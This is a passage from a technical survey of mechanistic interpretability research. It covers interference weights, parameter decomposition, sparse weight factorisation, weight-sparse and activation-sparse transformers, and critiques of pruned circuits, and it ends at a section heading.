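An attribution graph covers only one prompt. A broader explanation of the model would need the virtual weights between features over all inputs, but the matrix of these weights is dense even when few connections are intended.

The pentagon of five features in a plane shows why. Suppose five later features each read one of its five directions. Only five connections are intended, but because the directions overlap, all 25 pairs have nonzero virtual weights: 1 for each intended pair, 0.31 for neighbouring directions and −0.81 for the others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies unintended connections of this kind. They may do little harm, since a later feature that responds only to inputs above 0.5 would not respond to a neighbour's 0.31. But one can't identify them by size alone, because a useful weight elsewhere may be much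 smaller than the interference weight of −0.81 here.

On a single prompt, most of these weights have no effect, because a connection carries a signal only if its source is active. An attribution graph also leaves out inactive targets. If two layers have 10,000 features each and 50 are active in each, 100 million virtual weights connect the layers, but at most 2,500 of them connect active features. The graph is therefore sparse mainly because few features are active, and another prompt may involve different edges.

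Olah and colleagues say avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. They now consider these weights a central obstacle to understanding the model beyond individual examples. Simply merging graphs from many prompts may not help, because two features with an accidental connection can both be active on some of those prompts.

### Attention scores and connections between features

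Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves out query and key composition. An attribution graph can show that a head moved information from "Mary" to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Mary". In 2025, Kamath and colleagues addressed this by splitting the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose the stream at position $i$ contains features with strengths $f_a$ and directions $d_a$, and the stream at position $j$ contains features with strengths $g_b$ and directions $d_b$. Leaving aside what the features fail to capture, the score is

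$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

Each term connects a feature at the query position to one at the key position through one head. With 50 active features at each position, a head has 2,500 terms for each pair of tokens, so the explanation is short only if a few terms are much larger than the rest. As with composition between heads, the attention scores split into these terms, but the attention weights do not.

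A penalty on activations limits the number of active features, but every active input feature may still affect every active output feature. Farnik and colleagues therefore proposed Jacobian sparse autoencoders in 2025, which penalise the connections as well. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output. If $f_a$ are the input features and $g_b$ the output features, they add the penalty

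$$\lambda \sum_{a,b} \left|\frac{\partial g_b}{\partial f_a}\right|$$

Each derivative measures how much a small change in one input feature changes one output feature. If 32 features are active on each side, at most 1,024 derivatives can be nonzero, which keeps the calculation manageable. Farnik and colleagues found sparser connections in trained language models than in the same models with randomised weights, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the sparsity.

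Here the original MLP still does the computation between the two SAEs, so the edges describe the model's own MLP. This description is only as accurate as the SAEs' reconstruction of the MLP's input and output, and it holds only near a given input because the derivatives can change with the input.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices and looks for a split in which few of them matter on any one input. Researchers introduced two versions in 2025, attribution-based and then stochastic parameter decomposition. The second scales better, but neither had yet handled a full language model. Bushnaq and colleagues did so with a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes a weight matrix as

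$$W = \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent that reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate operations that the model stores in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

A second network predicts an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. Training pushes these values down while testing whether the subcomponents with low values are in fact unimportant. It multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its $g$ and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ therefore stays at full strength, while one with $g = 0$ can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training uses some random combinations of strengths and others chosen to change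 the model's output as much as possible.

This is a stricter test than switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, as in the XOR example, VPD has to count both as important even though removing both would be harmless. The test also rules out a trivial solution in which each training example has its own subcomponent that reproduces the right output, because those subcomponents would interfere with one another when several were active at once.

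The stricter test should also make explanations easier to combine. If one set of subcomponents explains prompt 1 and another explains prompt 2, the two sets together should still give roughly the right output on both. Attribution graphs of transcoder features do not guarantee this.

### How sparse and how accurate the split is

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 had more than a negligible average importance. About 205 of these, or 2%, had some importance at a typical token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use, counted somewhat differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This suggests that VPD, unlike transcoders, doesn't split its units further when more are available.

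Without $\Delta$ but with every subcomponent at full strength, the model's loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72. Keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance at each token raised it to 2.94. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training compute, so the sparse description loses a good deal of the model's performance. In an initial comparison, VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders at the same level of sparsity, but it no longer had a clear advantage when the methods had the same training objective.

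The split is most useful where several heads share a task. Layer 1 has a typical previous-token head, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread over several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been moderate or strong. A graph of heads would show several similar mechanisms, whereas this description shows a single pair of subcomponents.

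The subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up to the model's actual weights, so these nodes are more directly part of the model than transcoder features are. Bushnaq and colleagues edited what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects, and they had chosen a task that suited their method.

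The edges between subcomponents are less secure. For a source $c'$ and a target $c$, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate

$$\text{edge}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is how strongly a subcomponent responds to the stream and the star means that the derivative leaves out routes through other subcomponents. As in attribution patching, the derivative can be far too small where softmax is almost flat. One also can't calculate the model's output from these edges alone, because they summarise each relationship on one prompt as a single number without giving the function that connects the two subcomponents.

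### Six subcomponents or 150

The number of subcomponents in an explanation depends heavily on how one tests it. After "The princess lost", the model gives " her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues ran two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction. The first kept six subcomponents, which only had to predict " her" with the others turned down or off. The second also required the prediction to hold under random and damaging combinations of the others, and it kept 150.

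| Strength of the unselected subcomponents | Probability of " her" with 150 selected | With 6 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Chosen to do damage | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The small graph is easy to interpret because it has two routes with distinct roles. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through layer 3 attention, and the other detects the verb and favours a pronoun. The same six subcomponents also predict " her" after "The lady lost", but with a higher probability than the full model, because they leave out computations that favour other words. The prediction can fail if some of those computations are restored.

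For "The prince lost", the two searches found 6 and 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 subcomponents in the larger princess graph, 95 were also in the larger prince graph at the same positions. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the smaller prince graph, the model predicted " his". They suggest that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something counteracts it, an asymmetry that can't be seen from the small princess graph alone.

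Bushnaq and colleagues expect any search without such an adversarial test to find misleadingly small circuits. This concern would apply to many of the methods that prune heads, edges or features. The three-edge IOI sheaf is probably misleadingly small.

But 150 isn't the circuit's true size either, because the search for damaging combinations took only four steps, and a longer one might have forced the graph to keep more subcomponents. On ordinary text, the KL divergence between the model and the whole decomposition rose to 0.83 after 20 steps of such a search and to 40 after 320 steps. Complete robustness may not be desirable, because an adversary can combine many tiny, normally harmless signals into a large one. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm answer on how much robustness to require, but suggest basing it on the ablations one is likely to perform in practice.

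### Two sparse factors for one dense matrix

VPD's subcomponents are few on any input, but each still reads from and writes to nearly every dimension. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make these individual connections sparse. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

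The columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ define a set of intermediate units. Unit $i$ reads the inputs where column $i$ of $A$ is nonzero and writes to the outputs where row $i$ of $B$ is nonzero. An edge here is one nonzero entry of $A$ or $B$.

The method, called SWD, fixes the total number of nonzero entries in advance. It then improves $A$ and $B$ in turn so that $AB$ gives nearly the same outputs as $W$ on a small sample of the model's activations. Finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, so the algorithm looks for a good approximation. Another version uses no text and fits $AB$ directly to $W$. It reproduces the matrix more closely, but it preserves the model's behaviour less well when few nonzero entries are allowed.

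Yan and colleagues first replaced the output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 small. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. At "50% sparsity", $A$ and $B$ together have about 1.2 million nonzero entries, half the total number of entries in $W$.

| Replacement for the matrix | Tokens used to fit it | Rise in the model's loss | Edges per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWD, 50% sparsity | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 1,536 on average |
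| SWD, 75% sparsity | 16,384 | 0.0083 | 768 on average |
| Transcoder with 3,072 features | 2.05 million | 0.0005 | 3,840 |
| Exact dense factors | None | Essentially none | 3,840 |

To find a circuit, the researchers ranked the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on a task, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. At similar loss, SWD at 50% sparsity needed fewer edges than both transcoders and a modified form of VPD on all four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. They modified VPD because the original didn't reproduce a single matrix accurately enough for the comparison.

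In a variant of the test that set the other units to zero, SWD at 75% sparsity needed 12,303 edges (about 16 units of average size) to keep the full Greater-Than score, while the transcoder needed 184,320 (48 features with 3,840 edges each). SWD therefore seems to need fewer units as well as fewer edges per unit. The comparison somewhat favors SWD, because SWD's replacement raised the model's loss about 16 times as much as the transcoder's did.

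As a control, Yan and colleagues split the same matrix exactly into dense factors, once by singular value decomposition and once with random perpendicular directions. Both versions needed more edges than SWD. The sparse connections therefore account for much of SWD's reduction in edges, and changing the units is not enough by itself.

These circuits cover only one of GPT-2 small's 48 attention and MLP matrices, with the rest of the model intact. In the version fitted without text, three units were enough to keep 96% of the score on completing Python documentation. The three units may reproduce what the matrix contributes to the task, or the matrix may contribute little to it. Yan and colleagues therefore also measure how far the score falls when they remove the selected units. The results were more mixed when they replaced both matrices of the MLP and compared the result with an ordinary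 transcoder for the whole MLP. SWD often produced the same fall in score with fewer edges, but the transcoder was competitive at preserving the score and in the number of units.

SWD also worked on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. SWD needed only 2,048 tokens to reach a low loss, while the transcoders needed at least 67 million, and SWD's circuits again had fewer edges.

The edges are still part of the replacement, because an entry of $A$ or $B$ doesn't correspond to any single weight in $W$. The factors also aren't unique, and Yan and colleagues note that the units can change with the text sample, the starting point and the number of nonzero entries. The units that feed an MLP's neurons aren't independent, because they interact through the nonlinear function.

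Errors also accumulate as more of the model is replaced. With all 48 matrices replaced and 26.8 million nonzero entries in total, the model's loss was 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero entries on 16.4 million more tokens without adding any connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. But this trained the model to predict text rather than to match the original model, so it may no longer do every task the same way.

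A model of the same shape, trained from scratch with nearly the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. Its circuits were about as small as the SWD circuits on Greater-Than and on choosing a pronoun. On IOI and Python documentation, removing the selected units barely lowered this model's score or raised it, while removing the SWD units lowered the score. However, circuits in the model trained from scratch could include only MLP channels, which could be a serious handicap on a task like IOI that depends on attention heads.

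## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

Sparse factors only approximate a dense model. One can instead train a transformer whose weights are almost all zero, so that each edge in a circuit is an actual weight of the model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the main study of this approach in November 2025. They trained small models on Python code and looked for the circuits behind simple completions.

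### Keeping only the largest weights

The models closely resemble GPT-2. After every training step, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, but it starts from zero at each step. It stays nonzero only if a single update makes its absolute value larger than that of the smallest weight the method would otherwise keep.

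All weights start nonzero, and the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also tried penalising a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights, but this gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't spread one concept over many channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream). In GPT-2 small, which is dense, each MLP neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. The sparse models keep one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs of tokens.

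The training data was also unusually simple. OpenAI's GPT-4 models generated all 35 billion tokens, and 10 billion of those were deliberately repetitive code.

### Smaller circuits at the same loss

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible completions each. In one task, the model must follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

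For each task, the researchers searched for a small circuit by learning which nodes to keep. A node here is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a component's read from or write to one residual channel. Each removed node is fixed at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The final circuit has just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, at which the right answer typically has a probability of 86%. The search depends heavily on its settings, so the researchers tuned these over 256 runs for every combination of model and task.

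At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits' nodes in the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

However, part of the reduction comes from how they counted edges. If a circuit keeps ten residual channels and ten neurons that read from them, a dense model has 100 edges between the two groups, while a sparse model may have only a few. The number of edges would therefore fall even if both models needed the same number of nodes.

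Circuit size trades off against capability. With the width fixed, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss on code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduced both circuit size and loss. In a wider model, the same number of nonzero weights can be arranged in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

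By another measure of interpretability, though, models with more nonzero weights generally did better. Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values, to see whether "on" and "off" were enough to explain it. Some nodes seem understandable but need more than two values, such as one that distinguishes between text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

### The circuit for closing a string

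One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works as follows:

1. The embedding of the opening quotation mark writes to residual channels that the first MLP reads.
2. One neuron in that MLP detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another has a positive output for a double mark and a negative output for a single one.
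3. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second signal to the last token, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

The head uses only one query-key channel, so its attention score is a product of two numbers. With $q$ for the constant query, $k_j$ for the detector's signal at position $j$ and $v_j$ for the type signal, the head's contribution is

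$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q k_m}}$$

For example, if the score is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, the mark receives 88% of the attention.

Gao and colleagues checked that the query behaves like a constant by fixing it at one value over the whole training distribution. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, less than a fifth of the increase from setting the query to zero.

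The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few, the researchers are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following edges, without any examples of the task. The channel the head writes to also keeps its meaning outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose this node as a particularly clear example, and other nodes in the circuit are less consistent.

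OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) claims that these few edges are both sufficient and necessary for the task. However, the research paper tested necessity by removing whole nodes, which also cuts their edges to the rest of the model. The test therefore shows that the nodes matter, but not that each of the nine edges is necessary.

### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

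Another task is to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list is nested. The circuit for this task includes the averaging head mentioned at the start as an example of dense attention.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and a value channel of an attention head in layer 2 adds them up. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. If each of $b$ opening brackets contributes 1 and the context has $n$ tokens, the head writes the average, $b/n$. The circuit uses this number to measure how deeply the list is nested.

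A head in layer 4 turns the measure into a yes-or-no answer. It has an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that can absorb attention without contributing any value. The weight on position $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $c$ is the strength of the sink. A small average gives low scores, so the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. A larger average gives scores well above the sink, and the head raises the score of "]]".

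An average is a poor way to count, which suggests two ways to fool the model:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] |
| Short list within a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] |
| Long list within a list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | ]] |
| Short list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] |

In this simplified example, the long nested list has a lower average than the ordinary short list, so the model should close it with a single bracket. The stray bracket should have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues found both errors. Even the unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and its errors correlated with the activation of the channel that carries the average. This supports the explanation better than a low task loss does, because the search for the circuit didn't optimise for these failures. Dense models of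 similar capability also failed on long lists, though possibly for a different reason.

The short description of this circuit leaves out much of the detail. A head in layer 3 does nearly the same calculation as the one in layer 2, so the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and increased layer 2's to compensate. They removed the final MLP with a similar adjustment. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

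They also examined how a model tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token where the program assigns its value. When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it. This is key composition, as in the induction circuit. The relevant channels have 100 edges in total.

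The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and checking each one by hand took a researcher about a day. The team did not do the same manual check for the other 17 tasks.

### Bridges to dense models

Explaining a sparse model does little to explain the dense models people use unless the two work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps back.

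Training the sparse model and the bridges combines several goals:

- The sparse model should predict text well.
- The encoder and decoder should predict each model's stream from the other's.
- A run that starts in one model and switches to the other should give nearly the same output as the dense model.

The last goal makes it harder for the bridges to match the activations while the sparse model computes something unrelated. But training covers only the runs that switch models once, which leaves most combinations untested. Two four-layer models have eight steps each (four attention layers and four MLPs), so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to choose which model performs each step.

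To test the bridges, the researchers took a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They calculated how its activation would change if the string had opened with the other mark, used a bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. In a similar test, they changed a channel that indicates whether the next token should be a colon, as after "while True", or a new line, as after "return True". The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

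The researchers call both results preliminary, and they picked the two channels by hand. The tests show that a bridge can turn a meaningful change in the sparse model into a meaningful change in the dense one, but not that the dense model computes the signal with a matching circuit.

### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same capability. Most of a graphics processor's speed comes from units that multiply regular blocks of numbers, and these units are of little use when the nonzero weights are scattered. On an H100 processor, they perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the processor.

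Better software could recover some of the difference, but training has other obstacles. The optimiser still computes updates for weights that are currently zero, to determine which should become nonzero again. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training. The team expects that even specially designed hardware would not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because each weight needs its own route across the chip.

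Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping circuits small in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they still described this as a challenge in their abstract when they presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Barez and colleagues likewise list scale and computing requirements as unsolved problems in their 2026 survey.

Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They mainly hope to build a fully interpretable model roughly as capable as GPT-3, which might reveal circuits that also occur in larger models. Another option is to train a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model, but only on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

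Even if training took little compute, it is unclear how well the explanations would scale. In a comment on the announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could extend to larger circuits, noting that a model's high-level goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers agree that circuits for complex behaviour could be extremely large, since their nodes are so small, and suggest that people may need automated help to interpret them.

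### Do the pruned circuits describe the full model?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a strict test of explanations. It requires, among other things, that the result stay the same when any node outside the circuit takes any value it had in training. Setting those nodes only to their average values is a weaker test, and they found the stricter one much harder to pass.

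They still prefer the average to a value from a paired prompt. In one task, paired prompts have the same variable name but different types. A replacement from the other prompt would therefore keep the name intact, and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it.

A February 2026 replication of this work found more serious problems. It used sparse and dense models trained on short English stories and tested them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of IOI, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes instead of edges, so the smaller circuits in the original study are probably not just a result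 of counting edges.

The circuits also looked interpretable. But four further tests suggest that they often don't show how the full model works.

**A nonsense task.** The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word a typical probability of over 95%. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the real behaviour was easier to find. But there is no reason to expect the model to follow the nonsense rule, so the search must have created this behaviour by its choice of nodes. Wei and colleagues showed the same danger when they found circuits in speech models with random weights.

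**Missing attention.** In the full model, one head locates the name by attending strongly to it from the last token. The pruned circuit keeps none of that head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gives the right pronoun because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Some nodes represent something different after pruning. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model. An explanation based on activations in the pruned circuit can therefore be wrong about the same nodes in the full model.

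**Different generalisation.** In the simplified IOI task, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person, "him". The search used only prompts with one male and one female name. On those prompts, choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works just as well. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender:

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
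|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Samuel | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

The largest sparse model gave the right answer for 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. The researcher repeated the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender, so they follow a rule that fits the search's examples but isn't the one the model mostly uses.

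### Normalisation and stricter tests

Normalisation may explain some of these failures, because removing nodes shrinks the divisor and amplifies the remaining signal. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 to the signal for the right answer and the full model divides the stream by 20, which leaves a signal of 1. A circuit with only two of those nodes has a signal of 2 before division. If the divisor also falls to 2, the final signal is again 1, so the two nodes seem to reproduce the effect of all 20. With the original divisor, the signal would be only 0.1.

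When the researcher fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss, but not reliably more faithful. On same-gender prompts, the circuits in the largest model generalised better with fixed divisors, but those in a smaller model generalised worse. The search settings may have contributed to this difference, since all 100 runs for each model and task used the same ones.

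After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to reduce the loss, and this could hide a weak signal. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. Fixing the divisors would not remove it.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses a stricter procedure on a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic architecture. It keeps the divisors from falling below their values in the full model, and it scores each circuit against the full model's decision instead of the correct label. It also compares each circuit with random circuits that have the same number of nodes in each place. The study concludes that pruning made the model's weights more modular but not its computation. This doesn't settle the question for language models trained to be sparse from the start, but it is a reason not to infer simple computation from sparse weights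 alone.

The replication's author attributes these results to a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training. The replication also mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, because zeros gave smaller circuits. The author now thinks averages might have been more faithful, although even the simple pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes. It is therefore unclear how many of the original circuits have the same problems. The bracket-counting circuit at least correctly predicted a failure of the unpruned model.

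Setting all the removed nodes to fixed values at once also lets a search exploit removals whose effects cancel out. In a comment on the replication, a parameter decomposition researcher suggested instead ablating subsets of those nodes, chosen either at random or to cause damage, much as VPD does with subcomponents. Fixing the divisors would then be unnecessary.

Requiring the adversary to use the same ablations for a whole batch of prompts keeps it from tailoring them to each prompt and exploiting noise. Such a test can still make circuits far larger, as it did for "The princess lost". No one has yet shown whether sparse models would keep their 16-fold advantage under it.

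### What a single weight does

Studying one weight at a time in the intact model also avoids these pruning problems. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can predict when a weight matters over the whole training distribution.

They set sampled MLP weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. They gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe what the passages have in common. One function might return "true" at every digit.

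To test a function $f$, they restored the weight only at the positions it selects. Let $\Delta$ be the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere, $\Delta_f$ the rise when it is active only where $f$ is true, and $\Delta_{\neg f}$ the rise when it is active only where $f$ is false. The score is

$$\min\left(1 - \frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\; \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right)$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring the weight only at digits reduces that rise to 0.0001, while restoring it everywhere except at digits reduces it only to 0.0009, both terms are 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all positions.

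Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied this to a sparse model from the OpenAI study, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. To count in the last column, a weight needed a high average score over ten further samples of text and a clear difference from an uninterpretable weight.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
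|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Repeated testing widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions, although the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

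The reported share of interpretable weights depends on the test. The abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns in the table. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version of the study for ICML 2026, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Those ranges match the test on one new sample. By the strictest test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model lack a reliable description. The study's claim that most parameters have an explanation is true only if the zero weights are counted.

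The results also depend on how much a weight affects the loss. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect passed the strictest test. Dense models have few such weights, and when removing a weight barely changes the loss, measurement noise can hide any pattern. This could explain part of the difference between the models, although the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

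Looking at individual weights can reveal more than looking at a whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two-digit or three-digit numbers. Another weight in that model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from".

Most of the functions depended on a single token, and few depended on more than two or three neighbouring ones. A weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail the test, even if its role is simple. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. They would not replace a circuit, but they could help someone check whether a node has the role that a pruned circuit assigns to it.

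### Few active neurons instead of few weights

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit the number of active neurons but leave the weights dense. Their main model has five layers, each with 8,192 MLP neurons, and keeps only the eight most active neurons per layer at each token. Each neuron can still read from and write to all 256 dimensions of the residual stream. They trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

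Interpretability was measured on 100 random neurons. A language model described each neuron based on the passages where it was most active, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in other passages.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy of the guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 60.5% |
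| Random guessing | | 50% |

The dense model of the same width did only slightly better than the narrower one, so most of the improvement comes from limiting the number of active neurons. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the narrower dense model's loss. Across 35 models of different widths and levels of sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues found that moderately wider MLPs could offset greater sparsity. By their formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They haven't tested this in larger models.

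They also looked for circuits on single prompts. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons left active, and 20% with only those 11 removed. On 15 other prompts, 14 circuits reached the 95% level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

These circuits are small partly because so few neurons are active at any token. They also cover only MLP neurons and explain one prompt at a time, while Gao and colleagues' circuits have to work on every prompt in a task. The search chose neurons by their effect on the right answer and set all the others to zero, so the objections to pruned circuits apply here too. But strongly reversing a neuron that responds to hunger made "eat" much less likely, which supports the explanation.

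Korznikov and colleagues mainly intend the model as a test for other methods. Since its neurons are fairly interpretable and exactly eight are active at a time, researchers can check whether a method recovers them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For every neuron, they found the feature whose output direction best matched the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

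The transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates, which may have helped it, but it still performed better when the researchers changed the number of active features or the rule for selecting them. The result supports using transcoders to trace circuits, although they recovered the neurons only approximately even in this case, where an exact match was possible.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the same layer. Each sparse neuron's signal was mostly concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, while a typical dense neuron combined signals from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron, for instance, mixed signals related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. A dense neuron's weights had an average cosine similarity of about 0.60 with a weighted average of the corresponding sparse neurons' weights,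 compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. These results are what the superposition hypothesis predicts when a narrow layer imitates a wide one, but they don't show that ordinary dense models develop their mixed neurons in the same way.

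## Removing attention between most tokens

Weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train, and their attention can still be dense. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead trained existing models further until nearly all attention links between tokens were exactly zero. (The revised version, mentioned at the start, is titled *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.) The models still predict text about as well as before, and their circuits are smaller. But the extra training may have changed how the models work, so it is less clear what we can learn about the original models from these circuits.

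### A gate on every link

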